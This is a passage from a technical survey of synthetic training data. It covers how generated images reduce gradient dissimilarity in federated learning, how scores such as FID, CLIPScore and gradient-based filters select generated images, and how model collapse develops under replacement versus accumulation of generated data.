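Li, Esfandiari and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic data shuffling accelerates the convergence of federated learning under data heterogeneity*, studied the part that cancels. Their measure, gradient dissimilarity $\zeta^2$, is the average squared difference between each device's gradient and the average gradient of all devices. They pool generated images from every device, shuffle them, and hand them out again so that they make up a share $p$ of each device's data. Every device then has the same term $p\nabla f(\tilde D)$ in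 its gradient, where $\tilde D$ is the shared pool. The term drops out when the average is subtracted, which leaves

$$\zeta_p^2\le(1-p)^2\zeta^2.$$

With half the data generated, the dissimilarity falls to a quarter.

The quality of the images does not appear in this formula. If every device trained only on the same pictures of noise, the dissimilarity would be zero, and all the devices would agree perfectly on a useless model. The reason is that the formula compares each device with the average of the mixed data, not with the real data. A separate number, $\delta$, bounds the gradient difference between the real data and the shared pool. If a device's own gradient is off by $\lambda_k$, its distance from the real overall gradient after mixing is at most

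$$(1-p)\lambda_k+p\,\delta.$$

This is smaller than $\lambda_k$ only if $\delta<\lambda_k$, so sharing generated images helps most on very uneven devices.

Experiments by Li and colleagues support this. Each device trained a diffusion model on 75% of its own photographs, so the generated images contained nothing from outside the devices. With CIFAR-10 divided extremely unevenly among ten devices, ordinary federated learning took 88 rounds to reach 44% accuracy, while training with shuffled generated images took 4. When devices kept their own generated images unshuffled, accuracy sometimes fell below that of training on photographs alone, because each device then had even more images of the classes it already had. Having more images therefore does not by itself explain the faster training.

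They also tested the formula in a neural network. At $p=0.06$, it predicts that dissimilarity will fall by about 12%. The measurements agreed with this when they compared both datasets at the same weights. But when they compared two separately trained models, one with the generated images and one without, dissimilarity had fallen by half. The small change in the data had led training to weights where the devices disagreed much less, and a bound at fixed weights does not account for this effect.

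### Real, mixed and generated-only training

Huang and colleagues compared three datasets of equal size on ten devices: the original images, the filled mixture, and generated images alone. They tested three settings each on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 200 to 1,000 images per device from one, three or five classes. The mixture gave the highest accuracy in all six settings, though generated images alone did about as well on MNIST devices with few classes.

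The second bound is consistent with that. A balanced dataset of only generated images has a gradient difference of up to $g_{\text{diff}}$. For a mixture of real and generated images, the bound is $g_{\text{diff}}$ multiplied by the fraction of images that are generated. This fraction is 90% for a device with one class, so the mixture is almost the same as the fully generated dataset, and 50% for a device with five classes.

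*GeFL* (2024), a method for devices whose classifiers have different designs, also did better with real and generated images together than with generated images alone.

Qiang and colleagues also found a difference in speed. In their system, GenFL, the devices train only on their own photographs. The server trains another model on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and, in each round, takes a weighted average of this model and the devices' averaged model. They divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among 100 devices, ten of which took part in each round, and trained a ResNet-18. GenFL had the highest accuracy throughout. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose much faster with training only on generated images than with federated training on photographs, but it levelled off at a lower level. On CIFAR-10, it did not rise much faster.

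Qiang and colleagues attribute the speed to class balance. Ten devices with uneven data may not cover all 100 classes in a round, whereas the server's images always can. The lower final accuracy would follow if the effects of the devices' uneven data partly average out over many rounds and the generator's faults do not. Their settings also put generated images at a disadvantage. They used a guidance scale of 7, which reduces variety, and stopped generating at 300 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100, apparently per class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs per class. Lower guidance and more images would probably have raised the final accuracy.

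The generator in the *IMFL-AIGC* experiments was very different from Stable Diffusion. The paper describes it as a pre-trained denoising diffusion model of the original 2020 type but does not specify its training data. Such a model takes no text prompt and can generate only the kinds of images it was trained on. This one produced handwritten digits and German traffic signs, so it was almost certainly trained on MNIST and GTSRB, or something very close to them. If so, the low values of $\theta$ come from a generator that had already seen the task's own images, and they are little evidence about a general text-to-image service, the kind the payment scheme is meant for.

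In *WHERE to Generate Matters*, Lee, Park and Lee (2026) trained a diffusion model on the full training set of each dataset and used it to fill in missing classes on 20 devices. When they replaced it with SD-turbo, a fast text-to-image generator, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped. They attribute the drop to the generator and to shrinking its 512-pixel images to 32 pixels.

$\theta$ also does not rank datasets by accuracy. It is lowest for CIFAR-10, although MNIST digits are much easier to classify. With evenly divided classes, the networks in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* reached 98.6% on MNIST and 81.0% on CIFAR-10. Nor does $\theta$ show how much generated images help in the payment scheme. Compared with a version that ignored generated images, the scheme lowered the server's expected cost by 32% on CIFAR-10 and 33% on GTSRB, even though $\theta$ was more than twice as high on GTSRB.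 This cost combines payments with the loss predicted by the theorem, so these reductions are only indirect evidence about accuracy. A direct test would compare several generators on one dataset with the same classifier, but Huang and colleagues used only one generator.

Lee and colleagues came closer to such a test by keeping the generator fixed and changing how its images were distributed. They gave the devices 13,437 generated CIFAR-10 images in total, either spread evenly over all devices and classes or concentrated on each device's scarcest classes. They measured how much the directions of the devices' updates differed.

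| Generated images | Number | Reduction in disagreement | Real test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 55.5% |
| Spread evenly | 13,437 | 84.9% | 64.4% |
| Scarce classes first | 13,437 | 86.3% | 71.7% |
| All classes filled completely | 226,783 | 99.2% | 79.9% |

The two middle rows have almost the same reduction, but their accuracy differs by seven points. Lee and colleagues conclude that agreement between devices only loosely predicts accuracy, and that spreading the images evenly, at 67 per class on each device, left too few where they were most needed.

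The measured disagreement scores are oddly low, though. The score is 0 when all updates point the same way and would be about 0.9 for ten equally weighted devices with updates at right angles. Even without generated images, when accuracy was at its worst, it was only 0.00014, so the devices' updates pointed in almost the same direction. Something common to all the updates may have outweighed the differences that matter for recognising images. If so, a better measure might distinguish between the two ways of distributing the generated images.

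## Scoring and selecting generated images

Measuring a gradient difference requires a classifier. Many people instead score the images directly and keep the images or generator settings that score best. The two most common scores are the Fréchet inception distance (FID) and CLIPScore. According to *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026), such scores measure how faithful the images are, not how useful they are for training.

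### Fréchet inception distance

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID. A network called Inception, trained on ImageNet photographs, turns each image into a feature vector of 2,048 numbers. Let $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ be the mean and covariance of these vectors for the real images, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ those for the generated ones. Then

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

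where $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term measures how far the generated images have shifted on average, and the second how much their spread differs. With only one feature, the formula is $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a generated set with mean 0.5 and the right spread scores 0.25. So does a set with the right mean and half the spread.

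These two faults, a shifted mean and a loss of variety, may do very different amounts of harm. In *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection*, Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues (2025) studied linear regression trained on real and generated data together. They proved that for large samples, with enough real data, the error depends on the covariances of the two datasets but not on their means. With generated data alone, the means matter too. The theory treats one class at a time, so it ignores the boundaries between classes. It still shows how FID can penalise a harmless shift as heavily as a harmful loss of variety.

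FID also ignores labels, so swapping the labels of all the koalas and bears in a generated set would not change its score. Exact copies of the real photographs would score a perfect 0 but add nothing new. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) found a milder version of this copying problem when generating images from noised photographs. Fewer denoising steps gave a lower FID, but the images were too similar to the originals to be the best training data.

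Several experiments confirm that FID can be a poor guide to how useful generated images are for training. In *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026), adding generated images to real aerial ones worsened FID from 2.1 to 21.3, but the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 76.5 to 77.6. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (2025) found that neither FID nor any of six other scores correlated significantly with the results of networks trained on diffusion-generated retinal images.

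The damage also depends on the classifier, which FID does not take into account. Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026), in *GenSyn10*, made a copy of CIFAR-10 with three recent generators, and its FID was 35.2. They then fine-tuned 17 classifiers that already worked on CIFAR-10. After training on the generated images, a ResNet-50's accuracy on real photographs fell from 93.7% to 52.0%, while that of a ViT-Base went from 95.0% to 95.1%. (The ViT also trained at a lower learning rate, so its design may not be the only reason.)

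Selecting images by FID can still work better than selecting them at random. Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, generated 275,472 images of seven kinds of skin lesion, using 16 generator settings. They used each of 16 quality scores to select 8,012 images and trained classifiers on those alone. They measured $F_2$, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts missed lesions more heavily than false alarms. Images from the setting with the best FID gave 0.511, compared with 0.475 for randomly selected images and 0.542 for photographs. FID was the best of the 16 scores overall, but its advantage varied by class. It raised $F_2$ from 0.548 to 0.680 on vascular lesions, but gave 0.137 on dermatofibromas, no better than the 0.156 from random selection.

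Computing FID separately for each class would not have solved this, because a reliable covariance estimate needs about 2,048 real images and as many generated ones, and only one of the seven classes had that many photographs.

### CLIPScore

CLIPScore measures how well an image matches a text. If CLIP turns the image into the vector $v$ and the text into $t$,

$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\,\max(\cos(v,t),0).$$

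A cosine of 0.30 gives a score of 0.75. The score requires no photographs and can detect some images of the wrong object. But it is calculated separately for each image, so a thousand copies of the highest-scoring koala image would have a higher average than a thousand different koala images.

In *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested selection by CLIP score on images from EDM2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Adding a million random generated images to the ImageNet photographs raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 69.3% to 72.0%. Adding the million with the highest CLIP scores raised it to only 69.4%. When they fine-tuned an existing ResNet-50 on generated images alone, its accuracy was 71.9% with randomly chosen images and 62.6% with images selected by CLIP score. In a related check on CIFAR-10,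 the high-scoring images were closer to typical photographs of their class than to unusual ones.

Rezaei and colleagues had better results with images from text-to-image generators. On 100 ImageNet classes, choosing the images closest to the class name raised accuracy to 53.4%, from 49.8% with random choice. With images from StyleGAN-XL, which takes a class label instead of a prompt, the same method lowered accuracy slightly, from 54.1% to 53.4%. A likely explanation is that text-to-image generators produce images of the wrong thing for some class names, and the filter removes them. A generator trained on the classes themselves produces few such images, so the filter mostly reduces variety.

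### The CIFAKE study

Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, tried to predict the loss of accuracy from differences between real and generated images. They compared CIFAR-10 with two generated versions: CIFAKE, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a second set from EDM, a predecessor of EDM2. Compared with classifiers trained on real images, those trained on CIFAKE did much worse on photographs, especially of frogs, while those trained on the EDM images did almost as well.

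They first measured the distance between the centres of the real and generated images of each class, after reducing the feature vectors to two dimensions. With DINOv2 or DINOv3 features, the EDM images were closer to the real ones than the CIFAKE images were in 39 of 40 comparisons. In the other, the two sets of generated trucks were almost equally far from the real trucks. With CLIP features and UMAP, one of the two reduction methods, the EDM images were farther away than the CIFAKE images in eight of the ten classes, although the EDM images were better training data. The reduction also distorts distances. With DINOv2 features, CIFAKE's frogs were 2.9 times as far from real frogs as its birds were from real birds under UMAP, but only 1.3 times as far under t-SNE, the other method.

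The second measure was the entropy of brightness, which is high when an image's pixels are spread evenly over many brightness levels. Across the ten CIFAKE classes, larger differences in this entropy were associated with larger losses in F1, with correlations from 0.56 to 0.87 depending on the classifier and the brightness measure. Ten classes are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.53 to 0.97 for the highest correlation and −0.11 to 0.88 for the lowest. Paxton and colleagues also tried five brightness statistics in three colour systems, which makes it easier to find a strong correlation by chance.

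One study replaced CIFAKE images with photographs in steps of 10% to find out how much real data a training set needs. Results for frogs improved a great deal with only 10% photographs, and at 30% to 40% the classifiers did about as well as those trained on photographs alone. The study's stated aim in the introduction is to estimate the required share from the measured differences, but it gives no formula for doing so. The 30% to 40% figure comes from training a classifier at every step, which a prediction should make unnecessary.

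That range also doesn't show that the generated images were useful, because the study did not train classifiers on the same photographs alone. In a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, 30% is about 15,000 photographs, and the classifiers had already learned from ImageNet, so they might have done nearly as well without any CIFAKE images.

With only the frog images replaced by photographs, ResNet-50 identified almost all real frogs, but its precision for that class fell by 0.52 and its average F1 over all classes fell by 0.05. It had probably learned to label anything with the texture of a photograph as a frog. The same could happen in reverse when people add generated images only to rare classes.

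### Filtering by confidence

A confidence filter scores each generated image with a classifier or with CLIP and discards those with low confidence. *Training-Free Domain Generation for One-Shot Federated Learning with Server-Side Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a two-step version. CLIP compares the image with the prompts for all the classes, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities. The first step keeps the image only if its intended class has the highest probability. The second discards it if the entropy of these probabilities, divided by its maximum, is above a threshold, which indicates that the classification is uncertain. The server generates replacements until it has enough images.

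Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures for "koala", and a filter requires first that koala be the top class and then that its probability be at least 0.8. The counts might be as follows.

| Content | Generated | Koala is the top class | Probability at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear portraits | 800 | 800 | 784 |
| Half-hidden koalas | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Other animals | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Share of wrong images | 5% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
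| Share of half-hidden koalas | 15% | 12.9% | 3.7% |

The first step removes most of the wrong images and few correct ones. The second step removes only five more wrong images, along with 90 correct pictures of half-hidden koalas. Generating replacements restores the number of images but not their variety, because the replacements have to pass the same filter. In *SynthFaces* (2026), filtering generated faces lowered the average distance between a face and its nearest neighbour from 0.355 to 0.295, slightly below the 0.305 for real faces.

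Askari-Hemmat and colleagues instead steered generation towards high-entropy images, which improved accuracy. Uncertain images are valuable if their labels are right but harmful if not, and a confidence score does not distinguish the two cases.

### Selecting for variety

Other methods compare generated images with real ones and try to preserve variety. Rezaei and colleagues add one image at a time, choosing the one that brings the covariance of the selected set closest to that of the photographs. With 200 photographs and 800 generated images per CIFAR-10 class, this gave 54.5% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for random selection and 44.4% for the photographs alone.

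Liu and colleagues divide the photographs of each class into typical ones, which are the nearest neighbour of at least one other photograph, and unusual ones, which are not. This splits most classes roughly in half. They select generated images that resemble photographs from both halves but differ from the typical ones. On ImageNet, this method was usually better than random selection, by about one point or less. Similarity to photographs mattered most with StyleGAN2, the weakest of the three generators, while favouring variety worked better with better generators and larger training sets.

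### Weighting images by their gradients

Feature-based scores stay fixed during training, although an image that helps at the start may be useless later. Gradient-based methods update the scores as the classifier learns. Let $g_{\text{val}}$ be the average gradient on a small set of real validation images and $g_i$ the gradient on training image $i$. Their agreement is the dot product

$$a_i=g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_i.$$

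A small step of size $\eta$ on image $i$ lowers the validation loss by about $\eta a_i$. This scores single images, whereas the ratio $\theta$ compares average gradients for whole classes. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* derives the resulting change in the image's weight $w_i$,

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+c\,(a_i-\bar a),$$

where $\bar a$ is the weighted average agreement in the batch and $c$ is a positive number that depends on the step sizes and the total weight.

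For example, let $g_{\text{val}}=(2,1)$ and let three equally weighted images have gradients $(1,1)$, $(0.2,0.1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Their agreements are 3, 0.5 and −1, with an average of 0.83. Only the first image is above the average, so it gains weight and the other two lose weight, although training on the second would lower the validation loss.

*Let Training Guide Selection* (Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues, 2026) introduces FROST, a method that uses a running average of the gradients from real training images, so it doesn't need a validation set. FROST compares the average score of each generated batch with those of recent batches. If the average is moderate, it keeps the whole batch. Otherwise, it removes images with unusually low or high scores.

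They tested it on CIFAR-100 with all 500 photographs per class and about 2,000 generated images.

| Training images | FLUX.1 [schnell] | SANA | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| With all generated images | 80.3% | 79.3% | 79.5% |
| With a random three quarters | 80.3% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Selected by covariance | 79.9% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Selected by FROST | 80.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% |

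Most of the benefit came from adding generated images, and FROST added about one point or less. Covariance matching, which had helped Rezaei and colleagues when photographs were scarce, did slightly worse than no selection.

Images with moderate gradient scores were more useful for training than those with the highest scores. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier for 20 epochs, then continued for 30 steps with batches from different score ranges. Accuracy was 59.9% with moderate scores and 57.2% with high scores. The score predicts only the effect of a very small step, and a large gradient can raise it as much as good agreement can.

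### Learning the weights with a second network

A selection network can compute the weights from features of the images, which avoids keeping a separate weight for every image. Training alternates between this network and the classifier. The classifier takes a trial step on the weighted batch, and the selection network is updated to reduce the classifier's resulting loss on validation photographs. The classifier then takes its actual step with the new weights.

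In practice, training a network to select generated images often works no better than using all the images equally. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* gives noisy gradients as one of two reasons. The selection network's gradient had a signal-to-noise ratio (the squared length of its average divided by its variance) about ten times lower than the classifier's.

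The update rule explains part of this. As images with high agreement gain weight, $\bar a$ rises and more of the other images fall below it. The paper proves that if the agreements stayed constant and one image had the highest, that image would eventually have all the weight. Real training is less extreme, but a single image in a batch of 64 or 256 still had between a twentieth and a quarter of the total. If one image in a batch of 64 has a quarter of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the batch is equivalent to only about 14 equally weighted images. The selection network's gradient then depends heavily on which image has the most weight.

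Larger batches reduce the problem. In experiments, average accuracy was 71.0% with batches of 64, 72.7% with 256 and 73.8% with 1,024, though the largest batches need much more memory. The paper also derives an upper limit on the signal-to-noise ratio that rises with batch size, but this is weaker evidence because a higher limit does not guarantee a higher ratio.

The second reason is that the selection network often has too little information. Given only raw pixels, the network reached 68.2%, about the same as training without selection (68.3%). The best version used an image's similarity to its neighbours and to the class centres, how often a classifier forgot it during training, its class, and whether it was real or generated. Filtering by CLIP similarity also gave 68.3%. Filtering by a classifier's confidence gave 62.9% when the classifier was trained on the training data and 70.9% when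 it was trained on the validation photographs.

These gains may not carry over to ordinary mixed training. In all the tasks, the real training images came from a different distribution than the test images, for example paintings instead of photographs, while the validation images came from the test distribution. The selection network could therefore improve accuracy by reweighting real images as well as generated ones. The main comparison also leaves out a simple alternative, adding the validation images to the training set. Average accuracy on three of the tasks rose from 57.8% to 61.5% with five validation images per class, and to 65.4% with the full validation set.

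### Requirements and fair tests

| Method | Real images needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| FID | Thousands, without labels | One pass through a feature network |
| CLIP filter | None | One pass through CLIP |
| Classifier-confidence filter | Labelled images to train the classifier | Training it, then one pass |
| Selection for variety | Labelled images of every class | Feature extraction and comparison |
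| FROST | The labelled training set | A gradient for each generated image, usually for one layer |
| Learned selection | A labelled validation set as well | A second network, trial steps and large batches |

Every method has settings, such as a threshold or the number of images to keep, and choosing them by test accuracy makes the result look better than it is. Suppose 16 filters all produce classifiers with a true accuracy of 70%, and someone tests each classifier on 1,000 photographs. If the errors were independent, the best classifier would appear to reach about 72.6%. Testing every classifier on the same photographs reduces this bias, but it could still be as large as the gains selection usually brings. Paxton and colleagues kept the classifier with the highest F1 in each experiment and describe no separate validation set. Wu and colleagues support their preference for moderate scores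 with test accuracy on CIFAR-100, where they also report gains of about one point.

A fair test needs separate sets of real images for training, choosing settings and final testing. If a selection network learns from validation images, its settings should be chosen using different images. The test should also compare the selected images with several random selections of the same size, because a smaller set or a lucky draw can change accuracy on its own.

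Kumarasinghe and colleagues followed most of these rules. They used 8,012 photographs for training and 2,003 for choosing, and kept the 1,512 official test images for the end. They used their earlier comparison to weight each quality score separately for each class, then added 8,012 selected generated images to the training photographs. Over 30 selections, average $F_2$ on the test images was 0.556 with random choice, 0.570 with FID and between 0.584 and 0.587 with the weighted scores. They found no improvement over FID when they repeated the procedure with a ResNet-50.

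## How repeated training on generated data loses information

The losses described so far arise in a single round of training, because the generator learned from photographs. When developers train a new generator on the output of an earlier one, errors can also build up from round to round and lead to model collapse. This can happen even with a good generator. It also happens without images, even when the model is only a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean and a variance.

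### Refitting a normal distribution

Suppose we draw $n$ measurements from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ and use them to estimate its mean and variance. We then draw $n$ new values from a normal distribution with the estimated mean and variance, discard the old values, estimate again, and keep repeating the process.

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the one that makes the observed sample most probable. For the variance, it is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. A sample's mean lies in the middle of that sample, wherever the true mean is, so these distances come out slightly too small. On average, the estimate is $1-1/n$ times the variance of the distribution that produced the sample. Every round repeats the shortfall, so the expected variance after $t$ rounds is

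$$\mathbb E[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t\sigma^2.$$

With 100 values per round, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds. The fitted mean also drifts, and by then its expected squared distance from the true mean equals the other 63% of $\sigma^2$. The expected variance is always too low by exactly the expected squared error of the mean. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove that this also holds when the old values stay in the training set.

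Multiplying each variance estimate by $n/(n-1)$ makes it unbiased, so the expected variance stays at $\sigma^2$. In a typical run, however, the variance still shrinks towards zero, because each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1. Suppose the factor is either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. One increase and one decrease together multiply the variance by $1.5\times0.5=0.75$, so it shrinks over a long run with about as many increases as decreases. The average across runs stays at $\sigma^2$ only because a few runs have unusually many increases and their variance becomes enormous. With 100 values per round, the factors are much closer to 1, but the median variance still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds and 0.004% after 1,000.

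Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that when each round fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the previous round, using unbiased estimates, the variance goes to zero with probability 1. The expected squared distance between the fitted distribution and the original grows without limit, because the mean takes another random step each round. The original data need not be normally distributed.

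### Why rare cases vanish first

Suppose a generator produces each kind of image in exactly the proportion found in its training set, and each round trains on a random sample of 1,000 images. A kind that makes up 1% of real images has only a 0.004% chance of being missing from a given sample. For a kind that makes up 0.1%, the chance is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. Once a kind is missing, the generator never produces it, so no later round can bring it back.

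Common kinds last longer, but their shares drift too. Shumailov and colleagues show that only one kind is left in the end, and that each kind's chance of being the one left equals its original share.

The normal distribution also loses its extremes first. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean doesn't change, the share of values more than one original standard deviation from the mean falls from 32% to 10%. The share beyond three original standard deviations falls from 0.27% to less than one in a million. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of the tails early model collapse. In late model collapse, the fitted distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance.

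### Finite samples, limited models and imperfect training

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error, one of which is statistical approximation error. It comes from finite samples, as in the examples above, and shrinks toward zero as the samples grow. With $n$ values per round, for example, the expected variance of the normal distribution takes about $0.69n$ rounds to halve, which is 69 rounds for 100 values and 690,000 for a million.

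Functional expressivity error occurs when a model cannot represent the data. For example, a single normal distribution fitted to two separate clusters puts many values in the gap between them. On its own, this error occurs only once, because in the next round the model can represent its own output perfectly.

Functional approximation error comes from imperfect training, such as a poor choice of loss or the bias of gradient descent toward some solutions. It would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. If training reduced the variance by 5% each round, only 36% would remain after 20 rounds, however many images each round used. Strong guidance has a similar effect during generation. For large generators with millions of training images, such systematic errors probably matter far more than the error from finite samples.

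In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had the model continue every 64-token passage with 64 new tokens, fine-tuned the original model on those continuations, and repeated this for nine rounds. They tested the models on real articles by measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Fine-tuning on real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later rounds used only generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each round also included a random 10% of the original text, it rose only slightly.

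By the ninth round, the model continued a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the rounds, the generated text became mostly passages to which the original model assigned high probability, along with a few that it would hardly ever have produced. Part of this narrowing may come from the use of beam search, which reduces variety by design because it searches for highly probable continuations. Penalising repetition did not help, and perplexity doubled.

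### Replacement and accumulation

The examples so far use replacement, in which each round's generated data displaces all earlier data. Under accumulation, each round's data joins the earlier data, so the original real data stays in the training set. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two in linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. Each label is a weighted sum of $d$ inputs plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The first model learns the weights from $n$ real examples. It then labels the same inputs, adding fresh noise, and the next model learns from those labels.

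Let $\hat w_t$ be the weights fitted in round $t$, and let $e_t$ be the error that the fresh noise alone would cause. Under replacement, $\hat w_t=\hat w_{t-1}+e_t$, so every round adds a full error. Under accumulation, the new labels are only one part in $t$ of the training set, and the rest already agree on average with $\hat w_{t-1}$. This gives $\hat w_t=\hat w_{t-1}+e_t/t$. The noise is independent from round to round, so the squared errors add up, and the expected test error beyond the unavoidable noise is

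$$E_t^{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2d}{n-d-1}\,t,\qquad E_t^{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2d}{n-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac1{i^2}\le\frac{\sigma^2d}{n-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe proved the formula for replacement, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues later added the one for accumulation. Since $\pi^2/6$ is about 1.64, accumulation never raises the error more than about 64% above its level after training on the real data.

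Accumulation also gives later models more data. To separate this effect from that of keeping earlier data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third scheme, in which the training set grows just as fast but contains only output from the latest model. Under this scheme, the error grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The table gives the errors for 10 inputs, 111 examples per round and a noise variance of 1.

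| Rounds | Replacement | Growing set, latest output only | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.163 |
| 1,000 | 100.00 | 0.75 | 0.164 |

In this setting, more data slows the damage, but only keeping the old data stops it. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that, without old data, the number of samples per round must grow faster than in proportion to the number of rounds, and faster still if the estimates are biased.

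The regression result cannot show whether rare cases vanish, because only the labels are generated and the inputs stay the same. Gerstgrasser and colleagues partly addressed this question with experiments on language models. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, and treated these as the real data. The loss on test stories rose under replacement for every model and stayed level or fell under accumulation. Training on a growing set of purely generated stories again gave results between the two. Favouring likely words when generating the stories made performance worsen faster under replacement. A diffusion model for the shapes of molecules also got worse only under replacement, but most of the decline came in the first round of generated data. In a model of face images, accumulation slowed the rise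 in error but did not stop it.

### A fixed data budget

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, returned to the normal distribution and worked out what happens under accumulation when every round adds $n$ values. The expected variance no longer falls to zero but approaches

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}.$$

This is 98.4% of the original variance for $n=100$ and 84% for $n=10$. For large $n$, the fraction lost is about $\pi^2/(6n)$, with the same constant $\pi^2/6$ as in the regression formula.

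When data accumulate, each model needs more computing to train than the one before. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a fixed data budget, in which all the data stay in a pool but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. If every round adds 100 values and each model trains on 100, a training set drawn from 100 rounds' data contains on average one of the original real values.

The comparison of the three schemes covered normal distributions, linear regression, kernel density estimation, and both pretraining and fine-tuning of language models. Error with a fixed budget was higher than under accumulation and lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. In the normal distribution case, this happens because each model has the full error of its small sample, but its output makes up a shrinking share of the pool, so later models inherit little of that error.

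Kernel density estimation puts a small bump of probability around each data point. Sampling from the bumps usually spreads the data out a little, so replacement makes the distribution wider instead of narrower. In the simplest version, the error can keep growing very slowly even under accumulation, unless one chooses the width of the bumps carefully.

### Scarce and ample real data

Kazdan and colleagues also varied the amounts of real and generated data in a single round. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion weights, on between 128 and 12,000 real examples of instructions and answers, plus up to about 40,000 generated ones. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding a small generated set lowered the loss on real test data, and the best number to add was around 1,024. With more real examples, adding generated ones almost always raised the loss. Removing the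 generated examples sometimes helped more than doubling the number of real ones.

This is the same trade-off between random and systematic error as in mixed training on images. The turning point will differ for other models and tasks, and it is uncertain even here because no size between 1,024 and 4,096 was tested. The number of real examples explained 59% of the variation in test loss, while their share of the training set explained 34%, so keeping a fixed percentage of real data is not enough.

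### The single data point

In May 2026, King's College London announced that one data point from outside could prevent model collapse "in all cases" (*Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'*, 2026). News reports followed, including *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026), which presented tiny amounts of human data as a possible remedy. The announcement and reports were based on *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), which *Physical Review Letters* published in 2026 with Di Sarra as a fourth author.

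The study concerns exponential families, which are distributions of the form

$$f(s\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\exp\Big(\sum_a\theta_a\phi_a(s)\Big).$$

Each $\phi_a$ is a fixed, measurable feature of the data $s$, each $\theta_a$ is an adjustable parameter, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The study's examples include the Poisson distribution, which describes counts, and the Ising model, which describes magnets whose parts point up or down. The simplest case is a biased coin, whose only feature is the share of heads.

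In every round, the model produces $M$ samples, $m$ new samples arrive from an outside source, and the next model trains only on these $M + m$ samples. Maximum likelihood sets the model's average of each feature equal to the average in the training data. With no outside samples, the next round's average is therefore expected to equal the current one. The actual average still drifts randomly because each round draws a finite sample, and nothing pulls it back to its original value. It stops drifting only when the samples no longer vary, which for the coin means all heads or all tails.

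An outside flip can restore a side that the model has lost. For large $M$, Jangjoo and colleagues derive the long-run distribution of the parameters under maximum likelihood,

$$p(\theta)\propto e^{-2m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|\theta)},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model is from the outside distribution $q$. The number of generated samples does not appear, so $m=1$ can be enough to prevent collapse even if $M$ is enormous. The outside sample has to arrive in every round, however. One real data point at the start would not do.

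Preventing collapse in this sense is also not enough to keep the model accurate. For a fair coin and one outside flip per round, the formula makes every share of heads equally likely in the long run. The fitted share is as likely to lie between 0% and 10% as between 45% and 55%, so the model keeps some variety but almost no information about the coin. With $m$ outside flips per round, the fitted share is about as accurate as an estimate from $2m+1$ real flips, regardless of the number of generated flips.

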